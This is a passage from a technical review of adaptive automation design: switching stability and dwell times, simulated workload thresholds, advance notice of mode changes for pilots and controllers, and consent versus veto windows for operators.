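where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the *chatter bound*, is an allowance for bursts. With an average dwell time of 16 seconds and a chatter bound of 3, a system could change mode up to six times in a minute, whereas a fixed minimum of 16 seconds would allow at most four. They proved that for stable linear modes a long enough average dwell time works with any chatter bound. But the allowance has a price, because each extra switch can multiply the error by μ again. With a μ of 3, a burst of three quick changes could raise the error 27-fold before it started to decay.

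The dwell time given by the formula above is long enough to guarantee stability as either a fixed minimum or an average. A shorter time that works as a fixed minimum, found by a sharper test or by experiment, may not work as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example of a time that guarantees stability as a fixed minimum but not as an average.

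Hespanha and Morse showed that hysteresis can also slow switching on average, without any timer. In the system they analysed, a supervising program scores how badly each of several candidate controllers fits the process, and it changes controller only when the current score is worse than the best one by a set percentage. A larger percentage slows switching more. The scores can only grow at a limited speed, so the required difference takes time to build up. The operator's reading in the feedback loop has no such speed limit. It drops 20 points as soon as the automation comes on, so a hysteresis gap of less than 20 points hardly delays the next switch.

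### Why the theorem does not strictly cover an operator

The 16 seconds is an illustration, not a guarantee, mainly because the theorem requires every mode to be stable by itself. An adaptive system steps in because the operator may be losing control of the work. If the operator's error grows while they work alone, no dwell time in manual mode is long enough, and a longer one does more damage. Hespanha and Morse give a similar warning about machines. With nonlinear equations, forcing the system to stay with one controller for a fixed time can let the process run away before the time is up, so designers of such systems have mostly relied on hysteresis instead.

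The theorem also assumes that the equations for each mode stay fixed, whereas an operator gets tired, learns and changes tactics. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, call human cognition variable, dependent on context and only partly observable, and say it remains a major challenge to build models of it that support formal safety guarantees. They simulate a driver with a general computer model of human thinking, reduce the simulated behaviour to a small set of states, and have software search for a control strategy that is safe for every behaviour those states allow. The guarantee applies only if the real driver behaves like the reduced model, so they check the strategy against the full simulation afterwards.

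Delay also makes the theorem harder to apply in a control room. For machines, Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, prove stability only when the delays stay under certain limits and the average dwell time is long enough. For operators, the delay can be considerable because the body reacts to high workload only after it has begun, as de Greef and Arciszewski point out in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*.

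Even if all these conditions held, stability would not mean that the mode stops changing. The system with 180 changes an hour, which spends ten seconds in manual and 30 in automatic, averages 20 seconds between changes, which is longer than 16. If both handovers tripled the error, it would grow ninefold and decay sixteenfold over a full cycle, so it would settle. The system would be stable under the theorem, but its operator would still get the task back and lose it again 90 times an hour.

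The theorem still shows the need to measure how much worse an operator performs just after a handover and how fast they recover. Researchers have also tried to find a minimum dwell time directly. In *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*, Scallen, Duley and Hancock (1994) had six experienced pilots do three tasks at once to find the shortest acceptable cycles. The experiment they published the following year had mixed results for 15-second cycles, so it doesn't establish a clear minimum.

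### Simulations of when to start and stop helping

Few researchers have compared thresholds with timers on the same task. Rusnock's doctoral dissertation, *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation* (University of Central Florida, 2013), did so with a computer model of an operator. The simulated operator watches a map for icons that appear, disappear or move while looking for threats in video from a ground robot. Rusnock gave each small step of the work a workload score, added penalties for steps that compete for the same sense or hand, and based the timing on 150 people who had done the task. The model's workload correlated at 0.93 with the workload those people reported. They worked without adaptive automation, so this correlation does not validate the model's predictions about switching help on and off.

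In the adaptive version, the automation took over the map when workload reached a threshold. Rusnock first tested thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 40, using the same value to start and stop the automation, and then added 23, 24 and 25. Thresholds from 10 to 24 gave nearly the same result, as did those from 25 to 40, but there was a clear jump between 24 and 25. When there were many people to check in the video, average workload was 16.6 with a threshold of 24 and 18.8 with a threshold of 25, compared with 20.6 without automation. This is probably because the model adds up fixed scores, so workload moves in steps and changing the threshold matters only when it crosses a step. Real workload probably does not have such sharp steps, but the result supports testing closely spaced values before choosing one.

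Rusnock then kept the threshold for turning the automation on at 24 and compared two ways of deciding when to turn it off. One was hysteresis, with lower thresholds from 24 down to 5. The other kept both thresholds at 24 but required the automation to stay on for a minimum time, from 1 to 30 seconds. This minimum dwell time applied only to the automated mode, because the automation could come back on at any moment after turning off. The table gives average workload for low, medium and high numbers of people in the video.

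| Rule for stopping the help | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10.6 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Below 24 (no hysteresis) | 9.7 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Below 10 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Below 5 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| After at least 1 second | 8.6 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| After at least 10 seconds | 5.1 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| After at least 30 seconds | 3.4 | 5.1 | 10.5 |

Hysteresis made almost no difference until the lower threshold fell to 5, and even then a minimum dwell time of one second did slightly better. Lengthening the minimum helped mostly up to ten seconds. Rusnock had set a target of 1.5 to 7.5 for average workload. A minimum of five seconds or more met that target in all but the most demanding of six conditions, while no lower threshold met it in any. This is probably because the simulated workload rises and falls with every small step, so it soon dips below even a low threshold,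 but a timer keeps the automation on through the dip.

The longer minimum also lowered the operator's scores for situation awareness, so Rusnock recommended a minimum time where the goal is less workload and a lower threshold where the goal is to keep the operator aware. The two measures of awareness were the share of map changes that the operator caught personally and the share of time the operator spent watching the map. Time under automation counted toward neither, so both were bound to fall as the automation did more. The simulations therefore do not show that the operator would have understood the situation less well.

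Rusnock did not report how often the mode changed, and the model included no penalty for taking the map back, so a rule that switched modes every second would not have scored worse for doing so. The lower workload under long minimum times may reflect more total time under automation, so it is weak evidence on whether timers steady a system better than hysteresis does.

Two of these runs used the same thresholds of 24 and the same two-second minimum, but one checked workload every two seconds and the other every tenth of a second. With many people in the video, average workload was 16.6 with the slow checks and 12.4 with the fast ones. That difference is larger than the effect of lowering the starting threshold from 40 to 10. Designers should therefore report how often a system checks its trigger, along with its thresholds.

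Two shorter publications cover parts of this work. Rusnock and Geiger (2013), in *The Impact Of Adaptive Automation Invoking Thresholds On Cognitive Workload*, found that the trade-off between workload and awareness depends on the starting threshold and on how busy the task is. Their 2017 journal article, *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Adaptive Automation Revoking Strategies*, examines the rules for withdrawing help.

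### What stability costs

Every rule that steadies the mode also delays mode changes. In the system with thresholds of 65 and 35, an average over ten readings, and persistence times of ten seconds up and 30 seconds down, suppose demand jumps from 50 to 70. The average needs about 15 seconds to pass 65, and the persistence time adds ten more, so help arrives about 25 seconds after the jump. A jump to 85 brings help only about five seconds sooner, because the persistence time is the same however severe the overload.

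The system is even slower to withdraw help. If demand falls from 70 to 40 while the automation is on, the average takes about ten seconds to drop below 35, and the system waits another 30 seconds before handing the work back. If demand falls only to 60, the reading settles at 40 and the help stays on indefinitely, even though a demand of 60 would not have turned it on. The operator may spend long periods with less to do than the designer intended and lose track of the task.

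The delays for starting and ending help have different effects, which is a reason to set them separately. If help starts late, the operator stays overloaded. If it ends early, work returns to someone who may still be busy, which can restart the cycle. If it ends late, the main harm is lost practice and attention, which fade more slowly. This favours a short persistence time for starting help and a longer one for ending it, as in the example. The total starting delay, made up of smoothing, persistence and the automation's start-up time, must still be shorter than the time for which an operator can cope with the overload. A designer can find that time only by testing operators on the actual task.

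### When should an emergency bypass the timers?

Some situations cannot wait 25 seconds. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, a study of cruise control that keeps a safe distance, distinguish mandatory from discretionary changes of behaviour. A driver must switch from holding a set speed to braking when traffic ahead suddenly slows, but can choose whether to overtake a slow car. Hysteresis and timers suit discretionary changes, where waiting does little harm, but they can be dangerous for mandatory ones.

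De Greef and Arciszewski built this distinction into a design for naval command centres, where a crew has to identify and assess every aircraft and ship around its own vessel. Their *global aiding* relieves an overloaded crew member by taking over the work whose loss does least harm to that person's awareness. *Local aiding* is a safety net for a single case that the crew has missed or put off, and it starts when the time left to act runs short. Distance can usually stand in for time, so the trigger might be a hostile missile that reaches a certain range before anyone has engaged it, or an aircraft that is still unidentified at a set distance from the ship.

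The timers should apply only to global aiding. Suppose the crew must identify every aircraft before it comes within 20 kilometres, and one is 24 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second, when the crew becomes overloaded. In 25 seconds it covers more than six kilometres, so it will pass the 20-kilometre limit before the ordinary help starts. A workable rule is to skip the timers whenever the time left is shorter than the normal delay plus the time needed to act.

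Local aiding also has the advantage of not needing a mode change, because it deals with one aircraft and leaves the rest of the work alone. The thresholds and timers for the crew's workload can keep operating as before, and the intervention adds no switching.

An emergency can also require the automation to give up control. The reactor control system described earlier switches to manual when the reactor shuts down, and a minimum dwell time in automatic mode must not delay or prevent that switch. A dwell time should hold a mode only while that mode can still work, so it must also end if the automation reaches its limits or loses a sensor it depends on.

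Without a persistence time, one false reading can trigger the emergency path. Requiring two independent sensors to agree gives some of the same protection without the wait. The path also needs its own rule for ending, or it will oscillate when an aircraft flies along the 20-kilometre line. The system could release the case only when the aircraft is beyond 22 kilometres or, better, when someone has identified it.

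## How should a coming mode change be announced?

Well-chosen thresholds and timers make mode changes rare, but a change can still catch the operator unprepared. Intent preview addresses this by announcing the change beforehand. Many systems instead display the new mode only once it is active and rely on the operator to notice.

### Why an announcement at the moment of change is not enough

Most evidence on whether operators notice mode changes comes from airline cockpits. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, turning and vertical flight, and a strip on the main flight display names the active ones. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a name that has just changed. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of these changes.

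Mode changes that nobody commanded are a particular problem. Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the vertical mode change without a pilot's command. The display announced each change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. In December 2007, a Boeing 737 captain reported that another aircraft's wake turbulence had knocked the flight guidance out of the mode steering a turn. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller gave them a corrective heading, and they ended up about 70 degrees off course.

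Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots during a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. The ten captains and ten first officers came from two US airlines and flew only the Boeing 747-400. The researchers inserted events that a careful pilot should notice, including false changes on the mode display, and afterwards tested how well each pilot understood the modes. The pilots looked at basic flight readings much more than at the mode display, and they often missed automatic changes.

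Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe an event in which researchers put the aircraft into a mode labelled VNAV ALT during the cruise. In that mode it would not start down at the planned point unless the pilot changed the mode to VNAV PTH. Only four of the 20 pilots did so in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

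A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at it, but the nine who did look needed to know what the mode would make the aircraft do. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because an experimenter sat in for the second pilot and a real colleague might have caught the mistake. Even so, 16 misses out of 20 is a poor result for experienced pilots on their own type of aircraft.

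Mumaw, Billman and Feary explain in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that pilots usually expect an instrument to show a certain value, often based on their last glance, and start to investigate when the reading is very different. Their expectations also determine where they look. Attention to a monitoring task can decline in as little as 15 minutes, and Mumaw and colleagues conclude that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

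This explains why advance notice should work better than an announcement at the moment of change. The announcement has to catch the attention of an operator who has no reason to expect it, whereas a preview tells the operator beforehand where to look and what should appear there. US aviation guidance includes both approaches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests boxing or flashing a newly active mode for about ten seconds, and sounding an alert when the autopilot is nearing its limits so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects. Specialists call the second approach "bark before bite".

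### What a preview should contain

An adaptive system about to take over some of a busy air traffic controller's routine work might display this notice: "Taking over routine handoffs in 10 seconds. Workload high. Will start unless you press Cancel." The notice covers what will change, when, why, what happens if the controller does nothing, and how to stop it.

The first part of the announcement should describe what the system will do, because mode names are hard to interpret. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner in which researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found that similar-looking labels could accompany very different flight paths. Boeing designers later proposed a flight guidance system with only seven modes, whose display used plain words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". When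 the system hands work back, the announcement should also list anything unfinished and any instructions the automation has already given.

A countdown works if the system knows when the mode will change. Otherwise, the notice should give the condition that will trigger the change. Airliners show the coming mode but not its condition. When a pilot arms a mode, its name appears in white under the active modes, and the mode takes over once its condition is met. Aviation Today describes a crew who selected a navigation mode that would take over only within 7.5 miles of the planned track. The aircraft never came that close, and the crew probably did not realise that the mode had never taken over. A system that has announced a change should therefore also report when the change fails to happen.

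The operator needs to be told the reason for a mode change because they often cannot work it out. The MD-11 study found that 289 rules governed the changes between vertical modes and that the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. In adaptive automation, the operator may not see what triggered the change. Knowing the reason also lets them catch errors. For example, a controller who reads "workload high" when they are not busy can suspect the sensor and cancel the change.

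The last two parts, the default and the way to stop it, matter because an operator who does nothing accepts the default. The pilots who left the 747 in VNAV ALT had in effect chosen not to descend, without knowing it. The notice should include the control that cancels the change, so that the operator does not have to search for it during the countdown.

Mumaw's *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021) proposes an extra cockpit display that shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. The display is an add-on because manufacturers have been reluctant to redesign the main displays, which would raise training costs and make certification riskier. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics and Aviation*, a literature review by Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, also found prediction promising, partly because it could reduce the need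 for separate mode indicators. According to the review, designers can hardly add to existing displays without overloading users. In an experiment with US Army aviators, a more informative display did raise workload. All five parts of the announcement should therefore fit on a line or two, with any further explanation available on request.

### Seconds or minutes?

A few seconds' notice gives the operator time to look at the right part of the display, stop an action that would conflict with the change, or cancel the change. Researchers study this kind of notice when they measure how much warning drivers need before taking over from an automated car.

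Air traffic controllers have asked for several minutes' notice, which gives them time to plan. A controller who learns that the system will hand back part of the sector in five minutes can finish a complicated task first, put off another, or ask a colleague for help. They can also ask for the change to come later, which is more useful than only being able to accept or refuse it.

A notice given seconds before a mode change has to attract attention at once and leaves no time for reading. A notice given minutes ahead can appear unobtrusively on the display with more detail, and the system can revise it. The system can use its own timers to give notice several seconds ahead, but it needs a schedule or a forecast to give notice several minutes ahead.

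### Experiments in which notice changed behaviour

*In Time and Space* (Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues, 2023) tested advance notice with a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. The arm can move in seven ways, but a joystick controls only two at a time, so with the classic method the user presses a button to cycle through four modes. In the two new methods, software worked out the most useful combined movement and suggested it as a new mode, shown as an arrow. The user could accept the suggestion with the button before the arm followed it.

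Of the two new methods, the continuous one always displayed the best current suggestion. The threshold method displayed a suggestion only when it differed from the present movement by more than 20 percent, and used a vibration and a tone to signal this. Each of the 24 participants picked up a block and placed it on a target 24 times with each method.

| Average result | Classic | Continuous | Threshold |
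|---|---|---|---|
| Time per trial (seconds) | 31.0 | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Mode switches per trial | 19.6 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Workload (scale to 100) | 34.2 | 23.2 | 22.7 |

Both new methods were significantly better than the classic one on all three measures and did not differ significantly from each other. The gain cannot be attributed to advance notice alone, because the new methods also gave users better movements and needed only one joystick axis. In an earlier study by the same group, adaptive suggestions reduced mode switches but not time or workload. Pascher and colleagues then both showed the next suggestion in advance and simplified the joystick, so either change could explain the improvement. The suggestions also came from a script that knew where the target was, which probably made them more reliable than a real system's would be.

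The interviews showed a difference that the averages did not. With the threshold method, many participants switched as soon as they felt the cue. One tried working with eyes closed and found it went surprisingly well, but another did not know what to do when something went wrong, having forgotten there were other options. With the continuous method, participants considered the suggestions more carefully and felt freer, though less certain. Several people found the vibration and tone irritating. This suggests that an insistent cue for a mode change gets a fast response, which is useful in an emergency, but may also train people to accept whatever change comes next.

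A notice can also keep people from intervening unnecessarily. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, remote operators supervised automated vehicles and decided whether to step in. The display had a timer for stationary vehicles, and a visual alert appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. Operators intervened more often when the alert was removed, although the researchers had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help. The researchers' explanation is that the alert reassured operators that doing nothing could be the right response.

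This is indirect evidence for previews, because the alert described a vehicle's present state and not a coming change. The researchers also explained the result only after it had contradicted their prediction. But the explanation is plausible, and it supports stating in a notice what the system will do if the operator does nothing. An operator who knows this has less reason to step in just to be safe.

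### How early can a notice come?

A persistence time allows advance notice without adding delay. The system can announce the change as soon as the reading crosses the threshold and use the wait as a countdown. However, the system cancels the change if the reading falls back, so announcing at the first crossing alerts the operator to every brief rise that the persistence time filters out.

In the previous section's system, the automation comes on after the averaged reading has been above 65 for ten seconds. Suppose the reading rises above 65 84 times during a shift. Twenty of these are real increases that last for minutes. The other 64 are brief, and the number still above 65 halves every two seconds, to 32 after two seconds and two after ten. The mode therefore changes 22 times, whatever the system announces. The table shows what happens if the system waits different lengths of time before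 giving notice.

| Wait before the notice | Warning time | Notices | Cancelled | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 84 | 62 | 74% |
| 2 s | 8 s | 52 | 30 | 58% |
| 4 s | 6 s | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| 6 s | 4 s | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| 8 s | 2 s | 24 | 2 | 8% |

Each extra two seconds of warning more than doubles the number of cancelled notices. Cancelled notices act like false alarms, and an operator who sees three out of four notices cancelled has good reason to stop reading them. Waiting six seconds before giving notice reduces the cancellations to about one in five, but leaves the operator only four seconds to read the notice, understand it and object.

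The designer can give more warning by delaying the change. If the system waits six seconds and then gives ten seconds' notice, the persistence time becomes 16 seconds. Eight of the 28 notices (29 percent) are then cancelled, compared with 74 percent for the same warning time in the table. However, help arrives six seconds later, so after a jump in demand from 50 to 70 it would take about 31 seconds instead of 25.

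Another solution is to give notice in two stages. A small marker could appear when the reading crosses the threshold, and the full notice with its countdown could follow six seconds later. Operators could watch the marker or, if busy, ignore it. One of the robot-arm participants similarly suggested several levels of signal instead of a single loud one.

Returning work to the operator is easier to announce because the persistence time is longer. In the same system, the reading must stay below 35 for 30 seconds before the automation turns off. If dips below 35 follow the same pattern as rises above 65, the system can wait ten seconds and still give 20 seconds' notice, and only two of 22 notices would be cancelled. Operators also need notice most for this change, because they have to rebuild their picture of the situation.

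When a change is cancelled, the system should withdraw the notice visibly but silently. If the notice just vanished, an operator who had glanced away might make the mistake described earlier of believing that the mode had changed when it had not.

If the system must stay in each mode for a minimum dwell time, then after each change the display can show the earliest time at which the mode could change again. The operator then knows how long they can count on the current mode, barring an emergency. If the trigger condition for the next change is already met and only the dwell time is delaying it, the system can also count down to the end of the dwell time.

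Longer notice requires a forecast, and forecasts also produce false notices. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) describes warnings for a car that drives itself only under certain conditions. The car forecasts those conditions a few seconds ahead, typically in ten half-second steps, and estimates the probability that they will go outside its limits. It issues a standard warning above one probability and a critical warning above a higher one. The forecast must cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a margin.

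The simplest model in the paper treats a condition as a random walk, in which each step adds a random change to the last value. Uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose a car can drive itself only when visibility is above 100 metres. Visibility is now 120 metres, and the random change in each half-second has a standard deviation of 5 metres. Two seconds ahead, the standard deviation is 10 metres and the chance of being below the limit is about 2 percent. Eight seconds ahead, it is 20 metres and the chance is 16 percent. A system that warned when the chance reached 10 percent would give eight seconds' notice here, but in five cases out of six visibility would still be above the limit eight seconds later.

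A higher warning threshold would prevent many of these false warnings but would also delay the true ones. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed warning is than a false one. When a car is about to stop driving itself, a false warning is a nuisance but a missed one may lead to a crash, so it makes sense to warn even when the probability of a change is low. When automation is about to take over a few routine tasks, the two errors are closer in severity, and a higher threshold is better.

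### When should a notice interrupt?

Every notice takes some attention, and an overloaded operator has little to spare. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, measured this demand on attention with a version of the Honeywell system that holds back soldiers' less urgent radio messages. They based its rules on human etiquette, under which a good assistant interrupts a busy person to report an emergency but not to deliver trivial news.

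Eight volunteers with no military experience played platoon leaders while walking around a field. They kept count of the soldiers and civilians reported by radio, tracked three squads and solved arithmetic problems on a handheld computer. They received 8.7 messages a minute in the busy condition and 3.8 in the quiet one. When brain and heart sensors indicated high workload, the system sent low-priority messages to the handheld as text. Urgent messages still came by radio, after a louder tone.

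In the busy condition, the volunteers kept the counts and directed the squads significantly more accurately with the system than without it. They also responded to the arithmetic problems in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, though this difference was not significant. But their scores on questions about the low-priority messages fell from 30 percent to zero because they had left those messages unread.

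Only five people's scores were available for that comparison. Dorneich and colleagues report the drop as significant (p = 0.04), but they used an approximation that is unreliable for so few people. With five pairs of scores, an exact version of the test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.06. The drop to zero is still a clear warning that busy people may never read what the system sets aside for them.

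If a system delays the notice of a mode change, it should always delay the change too. A short delay does little harm when the system is returning work, so it can wait until the controller finishes a radio call, for example, and then give its notice and start the countdown. Help for an overloaded operator cannot wait, so its notice should interrupt, but briefly. A line of text may be enough if the automation is only taking over a routine chore, but a change that could conflict with something the operator is doing needs a sound as well.

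In the quiet condition, the system made little difference to performance, which suggests that people with time to spare can cope with interruptions. Quiet periods are therefore the best time for longer notices. Before the evening rush, a controller could read which tasks the system is likely to take over and what would trigger the change, and adjust the plan if necessary. A few words should then be enough when the mode changes.

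The system should time an announcement by what the operator is doing as well as by sensor readings. The Honeywell group's classifier identified workload correctly 70 to 95 percent of the time in mobile users, so it could mistake a busy operator for an idle one. Signs of activity, such as an open radio channel or a half-typed instruction, are simpler and more reliable reasons to wait. In an emergency, when the system skips its timers, it should announce the change as it happens and give the reason as soon as the operator has time to read it.

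## Should operators approve a mode change or veto it?

For every notice of a mode change, the designer has to decide what happens if the operator does nothing. With the notice in the previous section, "Will start unless you press Cancel", the change goes ahead. If it ended "Press Accept to start" instead, the mode would stay as it was.

Charles Billings, who co-wrote *Automation surprises*, used the term *management by consent* for systems in which nothing changes until the operator agrees. In *management by exception*, the change takes effect unless the operator objects. Both arrangements appear on a ten-level scale of automation published in 1978 by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. In the version researchers usually quote, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and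 then acts. At level 7, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, so the person can only override the change.

### What pilots prefer and what they catch

Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* and found that they strongly preferred to approve the automation's actions (management by consent), mainly because this kept them in control. Automation had surprised about 78 percent of them, which may partly explain this preference. But the pilots leaned more towards having only a veto (management by exception) when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Adaptive automation usually steps in when workload is high, so the survey supports consent less strongly for adaptive systems than for automation in general.

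Pilots also sometimes consent to actions they should stop. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents. In each, either the air traffic controller's clearance contained incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry out the clearance inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed action. They did worst when the problem was how the automation would carry out the clearance. Asking for approval therefore gives little protection unless the operator can see what the automation is about to do.

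### Consent against changes that operators cannot refuse

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared changes that needed the operator's consent with forced changes at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Their 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flying hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: tracking a target, answering radio calls, managing fuel and putting out warning lights. A computer model estimated workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the system picked the task that would bring the most relief if automated. When it fell below a lower limit, the system picked a task to return to the aviator.

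In the voluntary condition, the switch for that task changed colour as a suggestion, and the aviator decided what to do. In the forced condition, the system made the change itself. The aviators could not veto it, override it afterwards or turn on automation themselves.

Each aviator worked for ten minutes in every combination of condition and display. The sparse display showed only the automation switches, and the informative one added a panel with the estimated workload, the limits and some settings for the system's decisions. The table gives effect sizes as η², the share of the variation in a combined score that is associated with the difference between conditions.

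| Outcome | Voluntary against forced | Informative against sparse display |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.07 (p = 0.205) | 0.35 (p = 0.002) |
| Situation awareness | 0.58 (p < 0.001) | 0.29 (p = 0.005) |
| Trust | 0.34 (p = 0.002) | 0.11 (p = 0.098) |

Voluntary handoffs improved awareness and trust, and made no significant difference to workload. The awareness gain came mostly from one kind of question. The experimenters froze the simulation at intervals and asked, for example, which tasks the system had automated in the last round. Voluntary handoffs raised scores on such questions from 0.70 to 0.85 with the sparse display and from 0.57 to 0.82 with the informative one. People who have approved each change should remember it better, so this is good evidence that consent improves mode awareness. It is weaker evidence that the aviators understood the rest of the situation. They scored lower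 with voluntary handoffs on questions about the current state of the display, such as which warning lights were on (0.51 against 0.62, and 0.60 against 0.66). Deciding about the automation may have taken some attention from the tasks themselves.

The trust result is less clear. The aviators' questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly between handoff methods. The only individual measure that did was how much they watched the fuel task while it was automated, and they watched it less after voluntary handoffs. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But they set the automation to score only about 80 percent on most tasks, so watching it less could also have been a mistake.

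Consent also weakened the system's control over workload. With forced changes, modelled workload was almost the same for every aviator, with a standard deviation of 1.2 or 1.6 points depending on the display. With voluntary changes, the standard deviation was above 8 points because aviators could ignore suggestions.

The results for the displays are doubtful, including the rise in workload mentioned in the previous section. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the score for putting out warning lights, differed significantly between displays. According to the table of averages, the aviators did better on both with the informative display. Their efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 with that display and 0.62 and 0.64 with the sparse one. They also scored higher with the informative display on questions about what would happen next, although Vogl and colleagues report an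 advantage for the sparse display. Unless the table contains errors, the experiment gives no good reason to leave explanations out of a notice.

Vogl and colleagues recommend making handoffs voluntary by default, forcing them only in emergencies, and giving operators a quick way to take control back. Their experiment found advantages for voluntary handoffs over forced ones, but no condition included a quick way to take control back or a veto. It therefore leaves open whether asking operators for consent has any advantage over giving them a period in which to veto the change.

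### Fifteen seconds to refuse

*Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support for Air Traffic* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes a Delft experiment that did include a veto window. Eighteen students and staff directed simulated aircraft, though the results exclude two who performed much worse than the rest. The system counted decisions that created a new conflict, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the run, it proposed headings for 30 seconds. Each proposal took effect after 15 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

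In the most sensitive setting, support was active for 24 percent of the run, and participants created fewer new conflicts, gave fewer heading commands and set off fewer conflict alerts than without support. However, their total number of actions did not fall, because they also had to click to accept or reject proposals. Their ratings of total workload did not improve either.

The participants accepted about 85 percent of the proposals. As support became more frequent, they reported more frustration and effort and rated the system less acceptable. IJtsma and colleagues present these as findings, but the changes in acceptance ratings and total workload were not statistically significant, and the paper reports no significant result for frustration or effort. The participants' comments are more convincing. Many complained that the proposals interfered with their plans. They often put two aircraft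 on conflicting courses, intending to turn one later, and the system counted this as a bad decision.

The veto let participants keep to their plans, but they had to use it whenever the system misjudged what they were doing. Operators can also mistakenly veto good advice. Aircraft came too close only once in the experiment, after a participant had rejected a proposal, and a single event is weak evidence.

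IJtsma and colleagues concluded that adaptive support for decisions will be a problem until systems can infer what operators intend. Their participants were not professional controllers, whose plans are probably more elaborate and harder to infer. The experiment also had no consent condition, so the complaints may be about the frequency and quality of the proposals rather than the veto.

### How long should the veto window be?

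A veto window must give the operator time to notice the announcement, understand it, decide whether to object, and act. A clear notice, as described in the previous section, shortens the first three steps, and a dedicated key shortens the fourth.

Suppose that operators who object take a median of six seconds to veto. Response times usually include a few very long ones, so a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.5, the share of vetoes that arrive within t seconds is

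Φ(ln(t/6) / 0.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a ten-second window, ln(10/6) is 0.51, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.02. About 85 percent of the curve lies below that value. The table also shows an overloaded operator who takes twice as long, with a median of 12 seconds.

| Window | Vetoes in time, median 6 s | Vetoes in time, median 12 s |
|---|---|---|
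| 5 s | 36% | 4% |
| 10 s | 85% | 36% |
| 15 s | 97% | 67% |
| 20 s | 99% | 85% |
| 30 s | Over 99% | 97% |

Air traffic controllers have rejected a five-second veto window, and here it would miss most vetoes even from operators who are not overloaded. One design in the previous section gives four seconds' notice, which would catch only 21 percent of those vetoes. An operator who takes twice as long to respond needs twice as long a window for the same protection. Designers should therefore measure response times under the workload at which the system will give its notices.

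Lengthening the veto window brings diminishing returns. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes and the operator objects to 50. Going from five to ten seconds stops about 24 more unwanted changes, and going from ten to 15 stops only six more. If the longer window adds to the delay, each extension holds up the 950 wanted changes by five seconds, or about 79 minutes in total. That is about three minutes of delay per extra veto for the first extension and 13 minutes for the second. Whether the added delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unwanted change does.

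These figures include only operators who notice the announcement. If operators miss 30 percent of announcements, a ten-second window stops only 59 percent of unwanted changes, and no window can stop more than 70 percent. Past a certain point, making the announcement more noticeable stops more unwanted changes than lengthening the window.

A veto that arrives just after the deadline should still work if the system can undo the change without harm. The true deadline is the commit point, the moment after which the system can no longer simply cancel the action. For example, automation that has switched itself on but has not yet sent any instruction can still switch itself off.

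### Why one action?

A veto that takes several steps uses up part of the window. If opening a menu, selecting the change and confirming adds three seconds, only vetoes that would otherwise have taken less than seven seconds arrive within a ten-second window. The share of vetoes that arrive in time falls from 85 to 62 percent, or from 36 to 14 percent for the overloaded operator.

With a single-action veto, a controller who is typing when a notice appears may accidentally press the veto key before reading the notice. The system can ignore presses in the first second, since fewer than one genuine veto in 5,000 comes that early in the example above. The key should also have no other function, sit away from frequently used keys, and work only while a notice is displayed.

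Making accidental vetoes easy to reverse is a better remedy than adding a confirmation step. For a few seconds after a veto, the display could read "Cancelled. Press Accept to start anyway." A confirmation step would prevent more accidental vetoes, but it would slow down every genuine one. Accidental vetoes are also usually the less serious error because they leave the system in a mode the operator already knows.

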